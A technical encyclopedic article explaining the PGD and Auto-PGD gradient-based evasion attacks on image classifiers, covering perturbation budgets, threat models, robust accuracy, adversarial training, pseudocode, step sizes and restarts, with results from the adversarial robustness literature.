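# PGD and APGD: gradient-based evasion attacks on image classifiers

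## Adversarial examples, perturbation budgets and robust accuracy

Projected gradient descent (PGD) and its adaptive version, Auto-PGD (APGD), are algorithms that search for small changes to an image that make an image classifier mislabel it. Such a search is an evasion attack, meaning that the attacker alters only the input and not the trained model. Researchers use both algorithms mainly to test classifiers meant to withstand small changes. They run PGD or APGD against the classifier and report the share of test images it still labels correctly.

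Evasion attacks are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces them to work from 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. PGD builds on a 2013 discovery by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who found that they could change the output of deep image classifiers with alterations too slight for a person to notice. They named the altered images adversarial examples. Battista Biggio and colleagues independently developed a similar gradient-based method that year.

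### Images, logits and gradients

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. An ordinary 8-bit file stores the brightness of each pixel in each colour channel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and dividing by 255 puts every value between 0 and 1. The smallest difference the file can record is 1/255 on this scale, about 0.004. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels becomes a vector x with 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 entries.

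The classifier is a function g, with adjustable weights θ, that maps x to one number per class. These raw scores z₁, …, z_K are the logits, and the predicted class is the one with the largest logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

For instance, softmax converts logits of 4, 2 and 1 into probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. It keeps the order of the scores, so it never changes the predicted label. Training uses these probabilities to compute a smooth measure of error, or loss. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class y. In this example, the cross-entropy is 0.17 if the first class is correct and 3.17 if the third is.

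Training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights and updates the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the same loss with respect to the image. This gradient, ∇ₓL, has one entry for each pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. As in training, backpropagation computes the gradient with one forward and one backward pass through the network.

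In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a linear model to explain why tiny changes to an image matter. If a score is the weighted sum w·x over n pixel values, and the attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixel values, even though none moves by more than ε. With 3,072 values, an average magnitude of 0.1 and ε = 8/255, the score rises by 9.6. Random noise of the same size has almost no effect because its positive and negative contributions cancel on average. Goodfellow et al. argued that deep networks behave linearly enough to have the same weakness. Others attribute it to the features that networks learn from data, some of which are meaningless to humans. PGD works under either explanation,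 as long as the gradient gives a useful direction for the attack.

### The formal definition

Take an image x with correct label y, a distance d and a number ε > 0. In the formulation of Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which introduced APGD, a point x′ is an adversarial example for x if

$$\arg\max_k\, g_k(x') \neq y, \qquad d(x, x') \le \varepsilon, \qquad x' \in [0,1]^n .$$

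The last condition keeps every pixel value in the range that an image can have. The difference δ = x′ − x is the perturbation, and ε is the perturbation budget. Croce and Hein assume that the classifier labels x correctly. However, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that some papers accept any x′ whose predicted label differs from that of x, even if the prediction for x was wrong.

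The distance is nearly always a p-norm of the perturbation:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

For p = 1, the ℓp norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes to pixel values. For p = 2, it is the Euclidean length. As p goes to infinity, it becomes the largest single change, so an ℓ∞ budget of ε lets the attacker alter every pixel value at once, each by at most ε. Changing all 3,072 values of a small colour image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of size 0.031 in ℓ∞, 1.74 in ℓ2 and 96 in ℓ1, while changing one value from 0 to 1 gives a size of 1 in all three. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows one value to change by 0.5, or all 3,072 to change by about 2.3/255 each. Attacks under ℓ1 therefore tend to make a few large changes, while attacks under ℓ∞ tend to make many small ones.

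### Datasets and customary budgets

Most of the evidence about PGD and APGD comes from a few public image datasets. MNIST contains small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, frog and truck, and CIFAR-100 contains photographs of the same size in 100 classes. ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, and is the closest of the four to a realistic task.

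Researchers use conventional budgets for each dataset and norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, fixed ε at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for both CIFAR sets, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. The usual MNIST budget is 0.3 in ℓ∞, as in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which made PGD the standard attack. That paper gives its CIFAR-10 budget as 8, on the 0–255 scale, and confusing this with the 0–1 scale can easily lead to misreading older results. MNIST allows such a large budget because its pixels are nearly binary and a person can still read the perturbed digit. Accuracy is meaningless at ℓ∞ budgets above 0.5 on the 0–1 scale, because an attacker can then turn any image into the same uniform grey.

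Undefended networks misclassify images under perturbations far smaller than these limits. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made an ImageNet classifier mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change invisible to viewers.

The budgets assume that the correct label stays the same everywhere within ε, although the formal definition doesn't state this. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the assumption is only roughly true. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) ran a small study in which they showed people images that an attack had altered to fool their best model. They estimated that about 10% of these images no longer fitted their original label. If that figure is roughly right, a classifier that judged images exactly as people do would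 score around 90% on this benchmark.

### What the attacker knows and seeks

The norm and budget are part of a threat model, which defines what an attacker may do. Carlini et al. divide the threat model into the attacker's capabilities, knowledge and goals. They insist on stating all three, because a claim of robustness "in general" is either impossible to refute or trivially false.

A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs, which may be scores for every class or only the final label. NIST classifies intermediate cases, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights, as grey-box. PGD and APGD are white-box attacks, which fits the long-standing assumption in security engineering that an adversary will learn how a system works. A model that resists every white-box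 attack also resists every black-box attack with the same budget, but one that resists every black-box attack may still be vulnerable to a white-box attack. A black-box attacker can also run PGD on a substitute model, and the resulting adversarial examples often transfer to the target.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a specific label chosen in advance. Running a targeted attack once for each wrong class and keeping any success amounts to an untargeted attack that is slower but often more thorough.

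Attacks also differ in what they optimise. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of over 100 attack implementations, separates fixed-budget attacks from minimum-norm attacks. Fixed-budget attacks, including PGD and APGD, search the region allowed by a given ε for the point with the highest loss, which may well lie at the region's edge. Minimum-norm attacks, such as those of Carlini and Wagner, search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label and return a distance for each image. A fixed-budget run gives results only for the chosen ε, but a minimum-norm run gives results for all budgets, because an example at distance 0.02 counts as a success for every ε of 0.02 or more.

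Perturbation budgets do not describe real attackers very well. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred pictures without using optimisation. Carlini and his co-authors concede that the p-norm threat model is "highly limited", but defend robustness under it as a necessary condition for broader robustness, because a model that fails against tiny, precisely bounded changes will almost certainly fail against less restricted ones.

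### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

For a given model, norm and ε, the true robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model labels correctly at every point within the budget:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\; \min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max_k g_k(x_i+\delta) = y_i\big]$$

Here the indicator **1**[·] is 1 when the predicted label is correct and 0 otherwise, and δ ranges over perturbations that keep the image within [0,1]ⁿ. The minimum is 0 if any allowed perturbation causes an error. Computing this quantity exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so researchers approximate it for models of practical size by running an attack.

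An attack tests only a few of the points in the allowed region. If the model mislabels one of them, the image is not robust, and anyone can confirm this by running the model once on the altered image. If the model labels all of them correctly, either the region contains no adversarial example or the attack missed it, and the result doesn't show which. The robust accuracy that an attack measures therefore counts every robust image plus every image on which the attack missed an existing adversarial example. This makes it an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and the tightness of the bound depends on the attack. A lower bound requires proof. It is called certified robust accuracy, the share of images for which a proof shows that no allowed perturbation can change the label.

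The upper bound on robust accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger. At 8/255, the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry et al. kept 56.1% accuracy against a one-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20 steps. Only the last figure is a useful guide to the network's robustness. Weak attacks can overstate robustness by much more than this. Defensive distillation, a defence that trains a second network on the softened output probabilities of a first, appeared to cut the success of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then found adversarial examples for every image they tried. The defence had made the gradients useless to the earlier attacks without removing the adversarial examples, an effect now called gradient masking.

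Random testing would be an even weaker guide. A system that fails once in a billion random trials has about a 0.1% chance of failing at least once in a million, whereas an adversary deliberately searches for inputs that make it fail.

Many papers report the attack success rate instead, but they define it differently. Cinà et al. divide the number of images with a misclassified version within ε by the number of all test images. Images that the model misclassifies before the attack count as successes at distance zero, so robust accuracy is 1 minus the success rate. Other papers include only the images that the model initially classifies correctly. The CIFAR-10 network above classifies 87.3% of unaltered images correctly and 45.8% after 20 steps of PGD. Its attack success rate is 54.2% under the first convention and, if images that were wrong at the start stay wrong, 47.5% under the second.

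### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

The models that hold up best under these measurements mostly come from adversarial training, that is, training on attacked versions of the training images. Goodfellow and his co-authors tried it in 2014 with a one-step attack, and a network's error rate on such attacks on MNIST fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and his co-authors gave the idea its present form, as a problem with two nested parts:

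$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

S is the set of allowed perturbations, such as those with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255. The inner maximisation is the attacker's task of finding the perturbation that maximises the loss with the weights θ fixed. The outer minimisation is the defender's task of choosing weights that make this worst-case loss, averaged over images, small. The training program attacks each batch of images, computes the gradient with respect to the weights at the attacked images, and updates the weights. By Danskin's theorem, this lowers the worst-case loss if the function is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily in the experiments.

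A model's robustness depends on the quality of the inner attack used in training. At large budgets, networks that Mądry and his co-authors trained against a one-step attack resisted that attack but showed no robustness to PGD. Training against PGD produced the CIFAR-10 network with 45.8% robust accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the top RobustBench entry at the same budget had reached 75.28% against a stronger set of attacks that includes APGD. That entry classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier.

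## How PGD builds a perturbation

Adversarial training and the evaluation of a finished model both require finding an allowed perturbation δ that makes the loss L(x + δ, y) as large as possible. No formula gives this δ for a deep network, so PGD approximates it in small steps. Each step computes the gradient of the loss at the current image, uses it to move the image in a direction that increases the loss, and projects the image back into the allowed region if it has left. Gradient descent minimises a function, and Mądry and colleagues describe their attack as projected gradient descent on the negative loss, which is equivalent to gradient ascent on the loss.

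### The steepest step of a given size

Close to the current image x′, a smooth loss is nearly linear. For a small step s,

$$L(x'+s,\,y) \;\approx\; L(x',\,y) + \langle v, s\rangle, \qquad v = \nabla_{x'} L(x',\,y),$$

where ⟨v, s⟩ is the sum of the products vᵢsᵢ. The first term doesn't depend on s, so the best step is the one that makes the sum largest. In the formulation of Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, with α as the largest permitted step size, it is

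$$s^* = \arg\max_{\|s\|_p \le \alpha} \langle v, s\rangle .$$

The solution depends on the norm. In ℓ∞ the bound applies to each pixel value separately, so the attacker can maximise each product vᵢsᵢ on its own. The best choice is sᵢ = α where vᵢ is positive and −α where it is negative:

$$s^* = \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(v).$$

The predicted rise in the loss is α‖v‖₁. In ℓ2 all pixel values share one allowance. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits ⟨v, s⟩ to ‖v‖₂‖s‖₂, and the sum reaches this limit only when s points the same way as v:

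$$s^* = \alpha \,\frac{v}{\|v\|_2}.$$

Here the predicted rise is α‖v‖₂. (In ℓ1 the best step changes a single pixel value, which is too slow in practice, so attacks in that norm use other rules.)

For a gradient of (0.6, −0.1, 0.3), the ℓ∞ step is (α, −α, α) and the ℓ2 step is about (0.88α, −0.15α, 0.44α). The second pixel value has a sixth of the first's influence on the loss, but the ℓ∞ step changes both by the same amount because changing one value doesn't reduce how much the others can change.

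Mądry and his co-authors chose the sign step because it moves every pixel value by exactly α, regardless of the gradient's size, which makes it easier to pick a sensible step size. But it also has a theoretical drawback. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (Tao, Long et al., 2025) shows that the sign step equals an ordinary gradient step in which each pixel value has its own step size, proportional to 1/|vᵢ|, where vᵢ is the gradient for that value. The steps therefore don't shrink as the gradient does, and the method can fail to converge even on convex problems, where ordinary gradient methods succeed.

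### One step of full size

The simplest attack uses up the whole budget in a single step from the original image:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,\,y)\big).$$

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. It needs only one gradient, and for a linear model such as logistic regression, no other perturbation within the ℓ∞ budget raises the loss more. They tested it on a logistic regression model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and at ε = 0.25 the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

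Undefended deep networks can fail almost as badly. FGSM cut the accuracy of an ordinary MNIST network trained by Mądry and his co-authors from 99.2% to 6.4%. The method was less effective on ImageNet. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used it to attack Inception v3 and found error rates of only 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale. These rates include the images, about a fifth of the total, that the network misclassified without an attack. Making the budget sixteen times larger hardly helped, since a larger ε only lengthens the step, and the step's direction still comes from a single gradient at the original image.

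A long step can even lower the loss. For example, suppose that the loss along one pixel value is 2 + 0.1δ(6 − δ), with δ in units of 1/255. It rises from 2.0 at δ = 0 to 2.9 at δ = 3 and then falls. The gradient at the start is positive, so FGSM with a budget of 8/255 moves to δ = 8, where the loss is only 0.4 and the correct label is more likely than before the attack. Steps of 2/255 would instead reach δ = 2 and then alternate between δ = 4 and δ = 2. The loss is 2.8 at both points, close to the peak of 2.9.

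The loss of real networks is nonlinear in this way even within the usual perturbation budgets. Mądry and his co-authors found adversarial perturbations that had a negative inner product with the gradient of the loss at the original image. The linear approximation predicts that such perturbations lower the loss, so a single gradient step cannot find them.

### Many small steps and a random start

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, repeated FGSM with a small step size and computed a new gradient each time. Their basic iterative method starts at x⁰ = x and applies

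$$x^{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\Big\{x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t},\,y)\big)\Big\},$$

where Clip puts every pixel value back within ε of its original value and within the range an image can have. They used steps of 1 on the 0–255 scale and took the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε as the number of steps. That gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16, enough to reach the edge of the budget with a few steps to spare. Since the steps are whole numbers, the altered image stays one that an ordinary 8-bit file can store.

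*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* compares FGSM with the basic iterative method on 1,000 images and four ImageNet networks at ε = 16. FGSM produced error rates of 62% to 70%, and the basic iterative method produced rates of 73% to 79%.

PGD in the form that Mądry and his co-authors made standard adds one more element. The search begins at a random point within the budget instead of at the original image. The update is otherwise the same, and for a general set S of allowed images it reads

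$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{S}\big(x^{t} + s^*(x^t)\big),$$

where s*(xᵗ) is the steepest step at the current image and Π_S is the projection onto S, which returns the nearest point of S. Tao and his co-authors point out why the projection then becomes necessary. If the attack starts at x and takes T steps of size ε/T, it can never exceed the ℓ∞ budget. From a random starting point, or with larger steps, it can.

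With a random start, repeated runs on the same image can explore different parts of the allowed region. During adversarial training, a random start also gives an image a new starting point each time it is reused, so Mądry and his co-authors saw no benefit in running the attack several times per batch. Definitions of PGD vary. Croce and Hein's 2020 paper on APGD includes both kinds of start, while the MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, define PGD as starting from the original image. Papers that report PGD results should therefore state which start they used.

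### The whole algorithm

The following pseudocode attacks one image. It uses the ℓ∞ step, with the ℓ2 version in the comment.

```
Inputs: image x, correct label y, classifier g, loss L,
        budget ε, step size α, number of steps T

 1  draw a random δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
 2  x′ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1)
 3  L_best ← −∞;  x_adv ← none
 4  for t = 0, 1, …, T:
 5      z ← g(x′)                               # forward pass: logits
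 6      if argmax(z) ≠ y:  x_adv ← x′           # misclassified version
 7      if L(z, y) > L_best:  L_best ← L(z, y);  x_best ← x′
 8      if t = T:  leave the loop
 9      v ← gradient of L(z, y) with respect to x′   # backward pass
10      x′ ← x′ + α · sign(v)                   # ℓ2: x′ + α · v / ‖v‖₂
11      δ ← project(x′ − x) onto ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
12      x′ ← clip(x + δ, 0, 1)
13  return x_adv if there is one, otherwise x_best
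```

Lines 6 and 7 keep two records because the point with the highest loss is not always misclassified. Suppose a model has three classes and the first is correct. Probabilities of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30 give the right label with a cross-entropy of 0.92, while 0.45, 0.55 and 0 give a wrong label with a cross-entropy of only 0.80. An evaluation should count the image as broken if any point on the path fools the model, whereas adversarial training needs the point with the highest loss.

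Torchattacks, an open-source library of attacks for PyTorch, follows the same order of operations, with a default ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 10 steps of 2/255, but it returns only the last point. If an earlier point is misclassified but the last one is not, a user who checks only the returned image will record the attack as a failure, and the measured robust accuracy will be too high.

Each PGD iteration needs one forward and one backward pass per image, and checking the last point takes one more forward pass. Twenty steps on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 take 200,000 backward passes, compared with 10,000 for FGSM. Adversarial training with a 7-step attack takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training, because each weight update needs seven forward and backward passes for the attack and one for the update itself. Programs process images in batches to save time. Averaging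 the loss over a batch divides each image's gradient by the batch size, but this changes neither its sign nor its direction, so the steps stay the same.

### Projecting back into the allowed region

The allowed region is the overlap of two sets, the ball of perturbations with norm at most ε and the box of images with all values between 0 and 1. Lines 11 and 12 of the pseudocode deal with them one after the other. Projecting onto the ball has a simple formula in both norms:

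$$\ell_\infty:\;\; \delta_i \leftarrow \max\big(-\varepsilon,\ \min(\varepsilon,\ \delta_i)\big) \qquad\qquad \ell_2:\;\; \delta \leftarrow \delta\cdot\min\Big(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\|\delta\|_2}\Big)$$

Under an ℓ∞ bound, the program clips each entry of the perturbation δ to [−ε, ε]. Under an ℓ2 bound, it scales δ down to length ε if its ℓ2 norm exceeds ε. It then clips x + δ to [0, 1] to keep the pixel values valid.

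For ℓ∞ this two-stage procedure is exact. Both constraints apply to each pixel value separately, and together they only say that

$$\max(-\varepsilon,\,-x_i) \;\le\; \delta_i \;\le\; \min(\varepsilon,\,1-x_i).$$

The nearest allowed value is the nearest point in this interval. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that applying the two operations in either order gives this point.

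In ℓ2, the first stage shrinks the perturbation to length ε, but clipping may then undo part of the change to some pixel values, leaving the perturbation shorter than ε. The exact projection would use the remaining length to change other pixel values more, but the two-stage procedure doesn't.

In an example with two pixel values of 0.5 and 0.9 and a deliberately large budget of ε = 0.5, the proposed perturbation is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Shrinking it to length 0.5 gives (0.3, 0.4). The second pixel value can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches 1, so clipping then gives (0.3, 0.1), which has length 0.32. The allowed perturbation nearest to the proposed one is about (0.49, 0.10), which has the full length of 0.5. Clipping before shrinking gives (0.490, 0.098), which is much closer. Liang and his co-authors also found in their experiments that clipping first is the much better approximation,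 though it is not exact in general either. The ℓ2 attack in Torchattacks shrinks first.

Both orders produce images that satisfy the threat model. The original pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so clipping can only move an altered value back towards its original and cannot lengthen the perturbation. Shrinking cannot push a clipped value out of the pixel range. An inexact projection therefore produces no false successes, but it can make the attack weaker than its budget permits. The problem is worst in ℓ1, where budgets are larger.

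### Three pixels by hand

Suppose an image has three pixel values, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.99. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 ≈ 0.0314, and the step size is 2/255 ≈ 0.0078. To keep the arithmetic simple, the attack starts at the original image. The first pixel value can range from 0.4686 to 0.5314, the second from 0.1686 to 0.2314, and the third from 0.9586 to 1. The third range ends at 1 because pixel values cannot exceed 1.

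Suppose the gradient has the signs (+, −, +) at every step. The last column of the table shows the second pixel's value if the sign of its gradient instead changes from − to + after two steps.

| Step | First pixel | Second pixel | Third pixel | Second pixel, if its sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0.2000 | 0.9900 | 0.2000 |
| 1 | 0.5078 | 0.1922 | 0.9978 | 0.1922 |
| 2 | 0.5157 | 0.1843 | 1.0000 | 0.1843 |
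| 3 | 0.5235 | 0.1765 | 1.0000 | 0.1922 |
| 4 | 0.5314 | 0.1686 | 1.0000 | 0.2000 |
| 5 | 0.5314 | 0.1686 | 1.0000 | 0.2078 |
| 6 | 0.5314 | 0.1686 | 1.0000 | 0.2157 |
| 7 | 0.5314 | 0.1686 | 1.0000 | 0.2235 |
| 8 | 0.5314 | 0.1686 | 1.0000 | 0.2314 |

The first two pixel values reach the limit of the perturbation budget after four steps. The fifth step would move the first value to 0.5392, but projection returns it to 0.5314. The third pixel value would reach 1.0057 on the second step, but clipping holds it at 1, so it uses less than a third of its budget. If all the gradient signs stay constant, PGD produces the same result as FGSM followed by clipping.

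Additional steps matter once the gradient changes sign. In the last column, the second pixel value takes two steps to return to its starting value and four more to reach the opposite edge. FGSM would have left it at 0.1686, on the wrong side according to the later gradients. A run of only four steps would have left it at 0.2000, its starting value. If the sign had flipped at the edge, the pixel value would have needed eight steps to cross the allowed interval.

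Clipping also permanently discards the excess. If the third gradient turned negative after step 2, the third pixel value would move from 1 to 0.9922 rather than return to its previous value of 0.9978.

### Aiming at a chosen class

For a targeted attack, the program replaces the correct label with the desired label t and reverses the direction of the step, so that the loss for t falls:

$$x^{t'+1} = \Pi_S\Big(x^{t'} - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{t'},\,t)\big)\Big),$$

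where t′ counts the steps. The projection and the cost per step stay the same.

Kurakin and his co-authors introduced a targeted version of their iterative method because untargeted errors on ImageNet were often uninteresting, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. They targeted the class with the lowest predicted probability for the original image, so a dog could be classified as an airplane. In the comparison at ε = 16 described above, images from this attack had error rates of 99% or 100% on all four networks, compared with 73% to 79% for the untargeted version. These rates count any wrong label, not only the target. The gap was much smaller on the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and his co-authors, which kept 93.2% accuracy against 40 steps of untargeted PGD and 92.7% against a targeted version. The ImageNet result still shows that an untargeted run can fail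 on many images that have adversarial examples within the same ε.

*Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) reports that one-step attacks are much stronger when they aim at the class the model most easily confuses with the correct one, so the least likely class is not always the best target.

### Label leaking

FGSM is least reliable as a test of models trained against it. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and his co-authors trained Inception v3 on a mixture of ordinary and FGSM images. The model then classified 76.6% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly and 88.7% of FGSM images at ε = 8, so the attack was plainly not finding the worst case.

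"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" says an image's label has leaked if a model correctly classifies the adversarial version built with the true label but misclassifies the version built without it. FGSM uses the true label to compute the gradient, so the perturbation carries information about that label. Because the perturbation is also simple and predictable, the network can learn to recognise it and infer the label. Label leaking disappeared when the paper used an iterative attack, or a one-step attack aimed at the least likely class.

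Mądry and his co-authors attribute the problem more broadly to FGSM producing "a very restricted set of adversarial examples". For fixed weights, it produces only one altered version of each image, so the network can overfit to those versions without learning to handle the rest of the allowed region. In their experiments with large budgets, networks trained this way failed against PGD and performed poorly on unaltered images. At small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar points, in which case training with one step is reasonable.

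The evidence favours the broader account. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack had no access to the true labels, which Kurakin and his co-authors' explanation doesn't cover. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* found that adding a random start to one-step training helps prevent label leaking, as expected if the lack of variety causes it.

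A one-step test is unreliable even without the leak. Kurakin and his co-authors also trained a network on one-step attacks aimed at the least likely class. At ε = 8, it showed no sign of leaking and kept about 74% accuracy against the same kind of attack, but its accuracy against the iterative version was 3.0%, barely above the 1.8% of an undefended network.

The effect can also go unnoticed when an attack lowers accuracy overall. When Kurakin and his co-authors re-examined the MNIST network that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had trained on FGSM images in 2014, they found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than the leak prevented.

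## Step size, number of steps and restarts in PGD

Besides the budget, the user of PGD chooses the step size α, the number of steps T and the number of restarts. These determine how thoroughly the attack searches the allowed region. A poor choice makes the attack miss adversarial examples, which inflates the measured robust accuracy.

### How far a pixel value can move

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each pixel value can move within an interval of width 2ε, or less if it lies near 0 or 1. Each step moves the value by α, so crossing the full width of 2ε takes 2ε/α steps, rounded up. An attack with fewer steps cannot reach some allowed perturbations from some starting points, even if every gradient has the right sign.

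Mądry and colleagues trained with fewer steps than this. On CIFAR-10 they used 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the 0–255 scale. These steps cover a distance of 14, but the interval is 16 wide, so with a uniformly random start, one pixel value in eight begins too far from a given end to reach it. On MNIST, their 40 steps of 0.01 cover 0.4 of an interval that is 0.6 wide, which leaves one value in three too far away. Their test attacks used 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and 100 on MNIST, more than enough to cross the interval.

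The shortfall on MNIST is smaller than this arithmetic suggests, because most pixels are almost pure black or white. A black pixel can only become brighter, so its interval is 0.3 wide and 30 steps are enough to cross it. Only the grey pixels at the edges of strokes have too few steps to cross their intervals.

Steps can also be too large. At α = 2ε, each step moves every pixel value to one end of its interval, so the attack tests only the corners of the allowed region. Croce and Hein describe PGD with this step size as an "informed random search". It maximizes a smooth loss poorly, but it can escape points where the gradient is misleading.

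They ran PGD with three step sizes against 43 networks built to resist ℓ∞ attacks, using 100 steps and five restarts each time. The table gives the robust accuracy of four of these networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. One is an adversarially trained network by Mądry and his co-authors, and the others use defences from 2019 and 2020. The last column shows accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that includes two versions of APGD.

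| Defence | α = ε/10 | α = ε/4 | α = 2ε | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 44.9% | 44.8% | 46.5% | 44.0% |
| Feature scattering | 67.4% | 66.8% | 57.3% | 36.6% |
| Restricted hidden space | 17.0% | 13.8% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Jacobian regularisation | 1.9% | 1.9% | 9.7% | 0.3% |

The largest step works best on the second and third networks and worst on the other two. Step size has little effect on the result for the adversarially trained network, but changes it by more than 12 points for the third. Against feature scattering, even the best of the three step sizes leaves the measured accuracy 20 points too high.

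Researchers who tuned PGD against their own defences also disagreed about the best step size. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that a step of 0.01 lowered its model's accuracy more than a step of 0.007. In *ME-Net* (2019), the strongest attack used the smallest of three step sizes, 2/255 or about 0.008. Despite this tuning, ME-Net's evaluation overestimated its robustness. The defence masks parts of the image at random, and its reported robust accuracy of 52.8% fell to 26.3% when Croce and Hein attacked it with methods that allow for randomness, such as averaging 20 gradients at every step.

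### What restarts add

A restart repeats the attack from a new random point. The evaluator counts an image as robust only if every run fails on it. Averaging the accuracy over runs can overstate robustness. If one run succeeds on half of the images and a second run succeeds on the other half, the average accuracy is 50%, but the robust accuracy is zero.

Suppose a single run breaks a particular image with probability p. Then r independent runs break it with probability

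$$1-(1-p)^r .$$

For p = 50%, five runs have a 97% chance of at least one success. For p = 1%, 50 runs have a 39% chance, and for p = 0.1%, 1,000 runs have a 63% chance. A few restarts are therefore usually enough for images that PGD often breaks in a single run, but the others can require thousands.

A single long PGD run can overestimate a network's robustness, even when adding steps barely changes the measured accuracy. For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), raising the number of steps to 100 lowered robust accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. Marius Mosbach then attacked the network with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, and accuracy fell to 52.9%. Because that attack takes up to 100,000 gradient computations per image, Mosbach used only 1,000 test images. A sample of that size has a standard error of about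 1.6 points, which could account for part of the drop.

Mądry and his co-authors varied both settings on their adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3:

| | One run | 20 restarts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 steps | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 steps | 91.8% | 89.3% |

Restarts lowered accuracy more than additional steps did, but they required more computation. Twenty runs of 40 steps need 800 gradients per image, compared with 100 for the single longer run. On CIFAR-10, going from 7 steps to 20 lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%, and the other settings tested made little further difference. These figures date from 2017. For the CIFAR-10 network in the first row of the earlier table, the reported robust accuracy was 47.0%, three points above AutoAttack's result.

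### Is PGD a universal first-order adversary?

Mądry and his co-authors also used restarts to study the shape of the loss. They first ran PGD 20 times on the same image from different random points and recorded the loss at each step. It rose quickly, levelled off after a few steps and ended at similar values in every run. They then started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five test images. The final losses formed a narrow distribution without outliers, but the end points lay about as far apart as random points in the ball, so the runs had found many separate local maxima with nearly equal loss.

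From this they conjectured that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary. They proposed that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find significantly better maxima, so a network trained to resist PGD would resist all such attacks. They acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist, but expected gradient methods to have trouble finding them.

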